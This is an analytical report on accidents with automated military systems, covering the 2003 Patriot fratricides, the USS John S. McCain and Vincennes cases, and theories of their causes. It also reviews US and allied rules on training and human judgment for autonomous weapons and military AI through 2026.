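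Army researchers usually say that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war were fratricides, counting two aircraft and nine ballistic missiles. The figure of 25 per cent comes from adding the F-16 incident, which makes three fratricides in 12 engagements. Early press reports encouraged that count. CBS News, for example, called the F/A-18 the third known case in which a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. The lower figure is more accurate as a share of engagements, because the Patriot did not fire at the F-16.

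Neither percentage is a good guide to how dangerous the system was to pilots. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles and Patriot had intercepted them all, the fratricide rate would have been about 2 per cent, with the same two aircraft lost. Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, which was still serious because Iraq's air force never took off. Phil Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews did not think they were, because the computer had labelled one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. An order to leave aircraft alone would therefore have saved neither.

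### Operators who became supervisors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

Hawley argues that the operator's job had changed without anyone redesigning it. When Patriot was new, people controlled most of each engagement. Over the next two decades, engineers added automation to cope with faster and more varied threats, and crews gradually shifted to supervising the computer. The engineers left crews to handle whatever the computer could not, without checking whether people could do those tasks in the time available. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but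 the crews' training did not cover this.

The training still suited the old job. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed procedure until they got it right. The Army's inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. All this encouraged **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley puts little of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. He also faults the way the Pentagon buys software, which fixes requirements before users have tried the system.

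In October 2004 the laboratory made two recommendations:

1. Redesign the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that people, and not the computer, make the final decision to fire.
2. Reconsider how much expertise crews need, and train them to that level.

Hawley defines expertise as the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation, which takes difficult practice cases, coaching and several years in the job to develop. The Defense Science Board also wanted more human control, and exercises that included events the crew had not been briefed on.

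The argument fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. A tactical director with more practice might have remembered what returning the launchers to ready would do, or asked whether the two reports were independent. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a dead transponder, a faulty definition and a missing data link. Their most cautious option was to wait, which could have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

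Hawley's evidence also casts doubt on his second recommendation. He says people are very poor at monitoring a machine for hours and intervening at the right moment. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such work. If he is right, no training will produce a reliable supervisor, and changing what happens when the crew does nothing may help more. He accepts that automatic firing is necessary against a large missile attack, which would overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

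Direct human control does not prevent fratricide either. In March 2026 American F-15s were shot down over Kuwait, and Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilots were suspected. All six crew members ejected safely. A former pilot said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

### Training for the PDB-6 software

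The Army soon had a chance to apply the first lessons with Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software release intended to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, which Hawley compares to the combat information center on a modern Navy cruiser. The decision to fire would move from the two people in the battery's van to the new center.

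A unit underwent new equipment training for the PDB-6 test from the autumn of 2005 until the following summer. Hawley's team observed the training and became alarmed that the unit was completing its training events while individuals and crews were not meeting their performance objectives. The instructors paid too little attention to air battles, set inadequate standards and gave poor feedback.

During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Because the training had been poor, the testers also could not easily tell whether the software, the new command arrangement or the crew's preparation was at fault for a simulated fratricide.

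Hawley was not neutral, since his team was promoting the reforms that the test seemed to justify. But the Army Evaluation Center also concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The formal request to release the software mostly omitted these problems. According to Hawley, officials had handled earlier warnings the same way, calling them training issues that units could fix later, and units rarely fixed them.

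### Changes since the war

The first improvements were to equipment. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) described better identification software and satellite radios linking battalion command posts to higher headquarters. The radios were useful, but the battery that shot down the Tornado had lacked a different link, the one to its own battalion. The same statement said that operators received "extensive training" in realistic conditions, although the Army's own inquiry had found the opposite.

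Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the system cannot fire until an operator consents. Keeping the launchers on standby was supposed to provide the same safeguard in April 2003, but with Weapon Safe on, an order to ready the launchers cannot by itself trigger a launch.

Training changed less. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a trial course in which experienced soldiers coached a Patriot unit through deliberately difficult cases. The results were good, and units gained access to extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Crews also changed jobs so often that many left before becoming proficient. After a later trial, the Pentagon's chief tester reported that Patriot required expertise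 beyond "the current Army training standard". The Army Evaluation Center had reached the same conclusion about PDB-6.

By January 2017, Hawley reported some progress. The Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. Instructors used incidents like those of 2003 in their teaching and showed trainees how to question a classification. But courses were not much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script. His assessment covers crews up to that date and may not describe those serving in 2026.

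The rules for automatic mode have changed too. Under an Army manual quoted by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. But the computer had wrongly classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The restriction therefore helps only if the computer classifies the target correctly or someone questions the error in time.

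The officers making these decisions can be quite junior. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* reports that Patriot crews fired a record number of interceptors in June 2025 to defend Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked reporters to imagine being the tactical director, a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26. He stressed that the soldiers had deployed to the Middle East repeatedly. Those tours would have given them long experience of watching a screen, but not necessarily of the rare, ambiguous tracks that Hawley wants crews to practise on.

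## The new steering consoles on USS John S. McCain, 2017

The Patriot crews had qualified on the equipment they fired, but on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, the chief petty officer who taught sailors to use the new touch-screen steering consoles had received at most an hour of instruction. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the sailors on watch lost track of which console was steering the ship. The destroyer turned across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died in the collision. Investigators put most of the blame on training and supervision, but the consoles also made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that accidents of this kind begin years earlier, when developers settle a design before hearing from the people who will use it.

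### How the consoles worked

In the early 2000s the US Navy wanted to modernise its destroyers and sail them with fewer people. A traditional bridge could have a dozen or more sailors on it. The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, built by Northrop Grumman, would let as few as three navigate the ship, using touch screens that combined radar, charts, steering and engine controls. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, report that the first destroyer sailed with the system in 2011 and that the *McCain* received it in 2016.

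Sailors could steer the *McCain* from five places, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), a report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. They included the helm, where one sailor normally controlled both course and speed, and the lee helm next to it, where a second sailor could take over control of speed in difficult waters. Another, aft steering, was towards the stern and was for emergencies.

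In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering control passed from one station to another only after sailors at both had pressed a button. In backup manual mode, sailors at any station could take control without the other station's agreement. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The helm and aft steering each also had a large red override button that gave control to the station where it was pressed. The only sign of which station had control was a small box on each screen, with green text slightly larger than ordinary print.

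The *McCain* had two propeller shafts, and the software normally linked their throttles so that moving one slider moved both, which the Navy calls "ganging". To pass speed control to the lee helm, a sailor had to transfer each shaft separately from a drop-down menu. The throttles became unlinked during the transfer, and somebody had to tick a box to link them again. If nobody did, slowing one shaft would turn the ship towards that side.

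Steering, the port shaft and the starboard shaft could each be controlled from either the helm or the lee helm, so there were eight possible arrangements. The crew meant to use only two: all three controls at the helm, or steering at the helm and both shafts at the lee helm.

### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, distrusted the system. It had issued 63 alerts that month. Most were about steering, and most were fixed quickly. The Navy had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board, so the crew usually dealt with problems by restarting the system. At about 4:36 a.m., after another false alarm, Sanchez ordered the crew to switch to backup manual mode. He and two other captains had agreed that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters.

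At about 5:19 he noticed that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to control both course and speed, and he ordered the lee helm to take over speed control. Nobody had discussed this change at the navigation briefing. Bordeaux had joined the Navy in February, had steered the ship alone six times, and could remember splitting the controls only once or twice.

The times below come from Miller and colleagues and the Singapore investigators.

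| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5:20 | A supervisor moves the port shaft to the lee helm. The steering also moves there, and nobody notices |
| 5:20:39 | Bordeaux turns the wheel, gets no response and reports a loss of steering |
| About 5:22 | Sanchez orders 10 knots. The lee helmsman, Dontrius Mitchell, slows only the port shaft |
| 5:23:01 | A sailor in aft steering presses the override button and takes control |
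| Seconds later | A sailor on the bridge presses the button there, thinking it sends control aft, and takes it back |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering regains control |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker hits the *McCain*'s port side |

The ship had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current. When the steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began drifting left. Its course changed by 12 degrees between 5:21 and 5:22, and by 22 degrees in the next minute, after Mitchell had slowed the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017).

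Nobody has established exactly how control of the steering moved to the lee helm. Bordeaux, Mitchell and their supervisor all denied touching the control, but the system's logs recorded no malfunction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that somebody at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering. Mitchell also remembered ticking the box to link the throttles, though the logs showed that they stayed separate. Miller and colleagues write that he gained control of the starboard shaft before the order to slow down, but the Navy's account seems to put this later.

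The NTSB found that if someone had pressed the override button on the bridge when Bordeaux first called out, the crew would have regained steering and probably avoided the tanker. But many of the crew believed that the button transferred steering control to the stern.

### Training, procedures and borrowed sailors

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) gives the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It lists backup manual mode among the contributing factors. The board's separate findings, which PassageMaker reprints, state that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors" and that training had not ensured the crew could perform basic tasks such as transferring control.

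Mitchell and the supervisor had come from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had different controls and had run aground earlier that year. Because the *McCain* was short of people and the two men were already qualified on their old ship, the chief petty officer cleared them for duty without proper training on the new consoles. The supervisor said that colleagues had "just kind of" gone through the system with him. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* reports that the crew's response made the board question how the Navy assessed and certified its ships.

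Studying the manual would not have taught the crew everything they needed to know. The copy on board was three years out of date, and the instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control. When reporters built a replica of the consoles for ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, they found that the Navy's technical manual did not fully describe splitting steering and speed in backup mode and did not mention the box that linked the throttles. The consoles and software also varied from ship to ship, so a sailor who had mastered one ship's system might need time to learn another's.

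Tiredness made matters worse. The NTSB found that the watchstanders, Mitchell in particular, were acutely fatigued. Sanchez had wanted the extra sailors to have another hour's rest, so he rejected advice to bring them to the bridge early. The full team for entering port was due at 6:00, forty minutes after the ship entered the strait.

The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge. He and the chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Miller and colleagues found no consequences for anyone who had developed the system or decided to install it.

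### The return to physical throttles

The Navy first changed its instructions. In late 2017 it told destroyer captains to put one sailor on steering and another on speed whenever they used the system, the arrangement Sanchez had ordered. From autumn 2018, captains also had to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. The NTSB wanted crews to stay in computer-assisted mode except in an emergency, according to gCaptain. The NTSB also recommended that the Navy follow the established design standard ASTM F1166 when modernising such controls, GlobalSpec reports.

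In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would bring back physical throttles. Crews had told the Navy in a survey that they preferred them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. The first installation was due in summer 2020, and the plan covered 32 existing destroyers over seven years as well as new ships.

Physical throttles would probably have helped Mitchell, because two levers at different angles make a mismatch between the shafts much easier to see and feel. They would not have stopped the steering from moving to the wrong console, the error that started the emergency. The NTSB's advice to stay in computer-assisted mode addresses that error more directly, because in that mode two sailors have to agree to the transfer.

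### Ding's theory and its rivals

Military software has usually followed what engineers call the **waterfall model**. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and testing comes near the end. Operators may see the system only at that stage, when changing its basic design is slow and expensive. Ding's **software development lifecycle theory** holds that this makes accidents more likely in three ways:

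1. Developers produce confusing displays and controls.
2. They fail to foresee how units will use the system. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers, because a timing error grew while its computer ran continuously. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long.
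3. Operators find other faults during testing, too late for the developers to rework the design.

Ding contrasts this with two older bodies of work. Charles Perrow's **normal accidents theory**, from 1984, concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that a small fault quickly causes others. Such a system needs people on the spot who can improvise, because it is complex, and central control, because it is tightly coupled. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents were inevitable.

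Researchers who study **high reliability organisations** are more optimistic. They looked at groups such as the crews of US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, which operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. They attributed this record to deference to experienced operators, a habit of learning from failures, and authority that could shift between the centre and the people on the spot. Ding objects that scholars who apply either approach to military software usually begin their analysis after the equipment has reached the unit, and so leave out the contractor.

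| Explanation | Evidence from the *McCain* that supports it | Evidence that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Several controls could move separately, in a crowded strait | Much of the danger was predictable, since the touch-screen throttles went against the Navy's own design principles |
| High reliability organisations | The crew were tired and poorly trained | An experienced captain's workaround removed a safeguard |
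| Software development lifecycle | The modernisers did not consult the Navy's specialists in designing equipment for people | Destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident |

Ding writes that strong evidence for his theory would be an accident caused by a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been dealt with by more training. The *McCain* collision does not meet this demanding test, because practice with the override button would probably have been enough. It better fits his weaker claim that bad development creates the conditions the other two theories describe. Ding also writes that there is no evidence that users had a say in the redesign, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the Navy's survey.

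### The missing display on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew had about four minutes from when the aircraft appeared on radar to decide whether to fire.

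The display gave the altitude but not how fast it was changing. An operator had to compare readings taken at different moments and subtract in his head, on paper or on a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had used earlier versions of the system at sea during the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he asked for a rate-of-change display. His managers replied that the screen had little room, that more figures might overload operators, and that the radar might not measure altitude precisely enough. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy's review of the written requirements was one meeting of a few hours.

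Congress's auditors had been examining how the Navy tested Aegis and finished their interviews four months before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot have influenced what people told them. The auditors found that crews in the tests could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of simulated attacks. Such tests were unlikely to show how the display would work for a crew taken by surprise.

However, the missing display may not explain the error. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who reconstructed the events, found that Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number. Its old number, 4474, then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have learned, correctly, that this aircraft was descending. A rate-of-change display would only have confirmed the mistake. The crew needed a warning that the number had changed.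 Alternatively, an operator may have misread the falling distance to the airliner as its altitude.

All three explanations involve the design of the display, which supports Ding's view. Training may have mattered too. The officer who directed the ship's weapons was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Ding's view that even an excellent crew might have struggled is plausible, but he does not compare the *Vincennes* crew with a better-trained one using the same equipment. He does show that the Navy hardly considered the design as a cause, since its 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

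### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

Ding's other accident case is the Patriot incidents of 2003. He uses Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software organisation, to show that better development can reduce the danger. Its engineers release software in small steps and revise it with the people who use it. The programme that Kessel Run replaced had gone to Lockheed Martin in 2006. Ten years after the Air Force set the requirements for that programme, its developers still had little contact with users.

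In August 2021 the Air Force used Kessel Run's planning software to schedule flights in and out of Kabul as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The airlift moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days, and the military planned 2,627 flights, more than the software could comfortably handle. When the software began to fail intermittently, the engineers tested fixes on a separate copy while liaison officers relayed the planners' needs. The engineers had several fixes in place within 12 hours.

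This is good evidence that contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence about accidents. The software broke down, and nobody knows whether the older programme would have caused a crash or only a delay. Much of the testimony comes from people who led Kessel Run or worked there. Ding himself cautions that this was a single mission, and that a mishap would have had different consequences from those in his other cases. One likely result of a mishap was an aircraft taking off without a tanker to refuel it.

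### Separating design from training

A crew needs more training to use a badly designed system, so a fault in the *McCain*'s consoles does not rule out a fault in the crew's preparation. A wheel and two levers need little explanation, but sailors need practice to use two touch screens with eight possible arrangements. The Navy installed the screens partly to reduce the number of sailors it needed, and it gave the man who taught the crew at most an hour of instruction.

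Two other accidents in the same fleet that year, both on ships without the new consoles, support the diagnosis of poor training. The *Antietam* ran aground. The destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a cargo ship in June 2017, and seven sailors died. The Navy found that officers on the *Fitzgerald* did not know enough about the rules for avoiding collisions and that members of the watch were unfamiliar with basic radar. The fleet would therefore have had a serious training problem whatever consoles it used. But those accidents happened in other ways, and neither shows that a well-trained crew could have used the *McCain*'s consoles safely. ProPublica's reporters wondered whether any amount of training could have been adequate, but that goes too far given what the NTSB found about the override button.

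A simulator trial could test whether training or design better explains the problem. Researchers would give some crews the original touch screens and others the physical throttles, and train half of each group briefly and half thoroughly. Each crew would then have to split control of steering and speed in heavy traffic, late in a night watch. Training would be the better explanation if the thoroughly trained crews handled the touch screens safely, and design would be if they still lost track of who was steering. If thorough training made a large difference on the touch screens and little on the throttles, that would confirm that the design had increased how much training crews needed.

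The Navy's records could provide a rougher test, because the new instructions reached the fleet in 2017 and 2018 and the throttles were not due until 2020. A fall in accidental transfers between those dates would point to training and procedures, while a fall on each ship only after its refit would point to design. However, there are few earlier reports to compare with. The *McCain*'s officers had classed the system as a major problem by March 2017, but the Navy's database of faults in major ship systems contained no report that mentioned it until 2018.

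## What current rules require before autonomous and AI systems are used

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, would have required the touch screens on the *McCain* to give the crew clear feedback on the system's status if the screens had controlled an autonomous weapon instead of the ship's rudder. The 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the whole department and has detailed training requirements. But it doesn't specify hours of training or limit how many weapons one person may supervise, and it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

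The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if the operator can stop an attack. Patriot is semi-autonomous in its semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised in its automatic mode.

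Attacks on groups of targets are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

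### The clauses about people

Clause 1.2.a requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise **appropriate levels of human judgment** over the use of force. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 edition did not either. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The flexibility is reasonable, since a missile crew may have far less time to deliberate than a drone crew, but it also means that hardly any weapon could fail on this clause alone.

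The standard is weaker than officials sometimes suggest. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 edition of the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 edition does not contain the phrase either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claims that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This misdescribes the directive, though it may be right about practice, since according to Just Security there was no known report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

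The other clauses are more specific.

| Clause | Requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a(3) | Controls that show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and how to switch functions on and off | Designers |
| 2.4 | Policy for training individuals, units and staffs | The under secretary for personnel |
| 2.9.b(7) | Certification that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures | The service that owns the weapon |
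| 2.9.b(8) | Regular reviews of training, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions | The same service |
| 2.12.a | Use only in ways that match the weapon's testing and its operators' training | Regional and other joint commanders |

Clause 2.9.b(8) addresses Hawley's complaint about Patriot crew training. However, each service certifies its own operators, and the certificate does not cover the battle staff.

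The directive also does not require anyone to check that enough trained people are on duty. The Hawaii information centre would probably have passed a demonstration during the exercise of November 1941, but it was almost empty when the Japanese attacked.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before fielding, all three must verify that tests have shown the controls, doctrine and training to be good enough for people to exercise judgment, and that operators and commanders are using the training.

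The directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use by any route, including through a prototype or technology demonstration. An autonomous weapon fielded through a programme like the Predator's would therefore need review even if the programme were called a trial, unless an exemption applied.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
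2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft, again only against equipment.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

A Patriot battery defending an air base against missiles appears to fit the second exemption. But limiting a weapon to attacking equipment protects people only if its computer can identify targets correctly, and Patriot's computer twice failed to do so in 2003.

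In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers only the review, so the service must still certify its operators. This safeguard is useful because urgent programmes are the most likely to cut training short. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts saw the 2023 edition mainly as a clarification that added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits.

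### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

The most important exclusion for AI is clause 1.1.b(7), which exempts systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, this leaves out software such as Maven, which helps headquarters staff find targets but does not fire anything. The directive covers the same function when it is part of a weapon, because semi-autonomous weapons include those that point out possible targets or rank selected ones. Moving a target-ranking program from a missile launcher to a headquarters computer could therefore remove the duty to certify its operators, although they would rely on it just as much. Section 3 does require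 rigorous tests of AI in weapons, so NOTUS overstates the gap when it reports that the directive has no testing rules for AI.

Targeting software is still subject to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved a new version of that doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. A chapter on the future anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such systems, targeting staff would become supervisors, as Patriot crews did. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The Pentagon said its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which can be true of current systems even if the doctrine is right about future ones.

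### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. His order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), called for AI systems that respect the chain of command but did not prescribe any wording. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new edition by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

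The same memorandum ordered standard methods for testing AI and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop an AI curriculum covering what current systems can and cannot do. The curriculum would also reach people who use software the directive does not cover. The memorandum does not set a length for the course or require people to complete it before using any particular system.

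Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, thought any policy might be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind adoption-capacity theory, oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He was less worried about the update because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should pass a law requiring human judgment over the use of force.

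A Senate committee had already approved a bill that would do so. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill emphasises human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, according to NOTUS. This would extend the standard to targeting software, though the bill does not define "appropriate" either.

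### Speed and the risk of imperfect systems

The Pentagon's AI strategy, a January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force. He saw military AI as a race, in which a force that adopts the technology slowly will lose to one that learns by using it. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Those requirements include many training rules, such as the ones in Directive 3000.09.

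Commercial models improve quickly, so a model would be obsolete by the end of a two-year approval process. But replacing models often makes training harder, because staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again with the next, like the sailors who moved from the *Antietam* to the *McCain*. Whether delay does more harm than error also depends on what the system is used for. A missile strike on a friendly aircraft is irreversible, unlike a poor summary of a supply report, which an officer can correct.

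The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers under Directive 3000.09, set up a team to assess AI models, and cover AI in its annual cybersecurity training. That training may help staff protect a system, but it will not teach a targeting team when to doubt the system's output.

The case for speed is stronger for defences against drones, the subject of Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026, because a base without them can be attacked while it waits for approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they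 need, and officials may give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.

Under the same memorandum, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel, permissions and training. This is close to the four conditions for use set out at the start. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

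On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a permanent Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project's leaders promised in a letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The Army's guidance of 1 October calls for larger career fields in robotics and uncrewed systems, but also for faster fielding by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Predator's history suggests that the career fields need to grow before fielding speeds up.

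### The offices that check

Directive 3000.09 relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to set standards for realistic tests, judge whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decide what data to collect after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent of the office's staff and 80 per cent of its budget. In his memorandum he justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and argued that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons.

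Former test directors objected, and they have a good case, given the office's findings on the Predator and Patriot. Some work may well have been duplicated, since the services also test their own weapons, but a service that wants a weapon has a reason to play down bad results. An independent tester's warning may not stop commanders from using a weapon, as when they used the Predator in Afghanistan despite the office's criticism.

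The Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI is also short of staff, with three of its 10 posts filled by February 2026, according to a GAO report described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, although Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

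GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after delivery (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of these 10 were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common the problems are. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the principles come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

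### Britain and the international commitments

Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024. It covers military AI generally, including the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Project teams must ensure that a system's users have suitable training and understand the system. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI, so oversight is largely internal.

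The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Those states undertake to train both the operators who use military AI and the officers who approve its use, though no outside body inspects the training. The training is meant to ensure that they understand the technology's limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

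A UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its 2023 report recommended "appropriate training and instructions for human operators". The group works by consensus, and governments still disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not reached the UN's goal of a binding agreement by 2026. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference that November.

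None of these documents sets hours of training or a number of systems per supervisor.

| Document | Binding? | Who checks compliance | Numbers it does set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | The services, senior reviewers and the test office | Two senior reviews, unless exempt |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, within the executive branch, but not enforceable in court | The White House and the agencies | 90 and 120 days for new policies |
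| January 2026 AI strategy | Yes, within the Pentagon | The Pentagon's leaders | 30 days to adopt new models |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Yes, by law | Congress | Deadlines for reports and new bodies |
| JSP 936 | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | The ministry's own officials | None for operators |
| Political Declaration | No | Each state | None |
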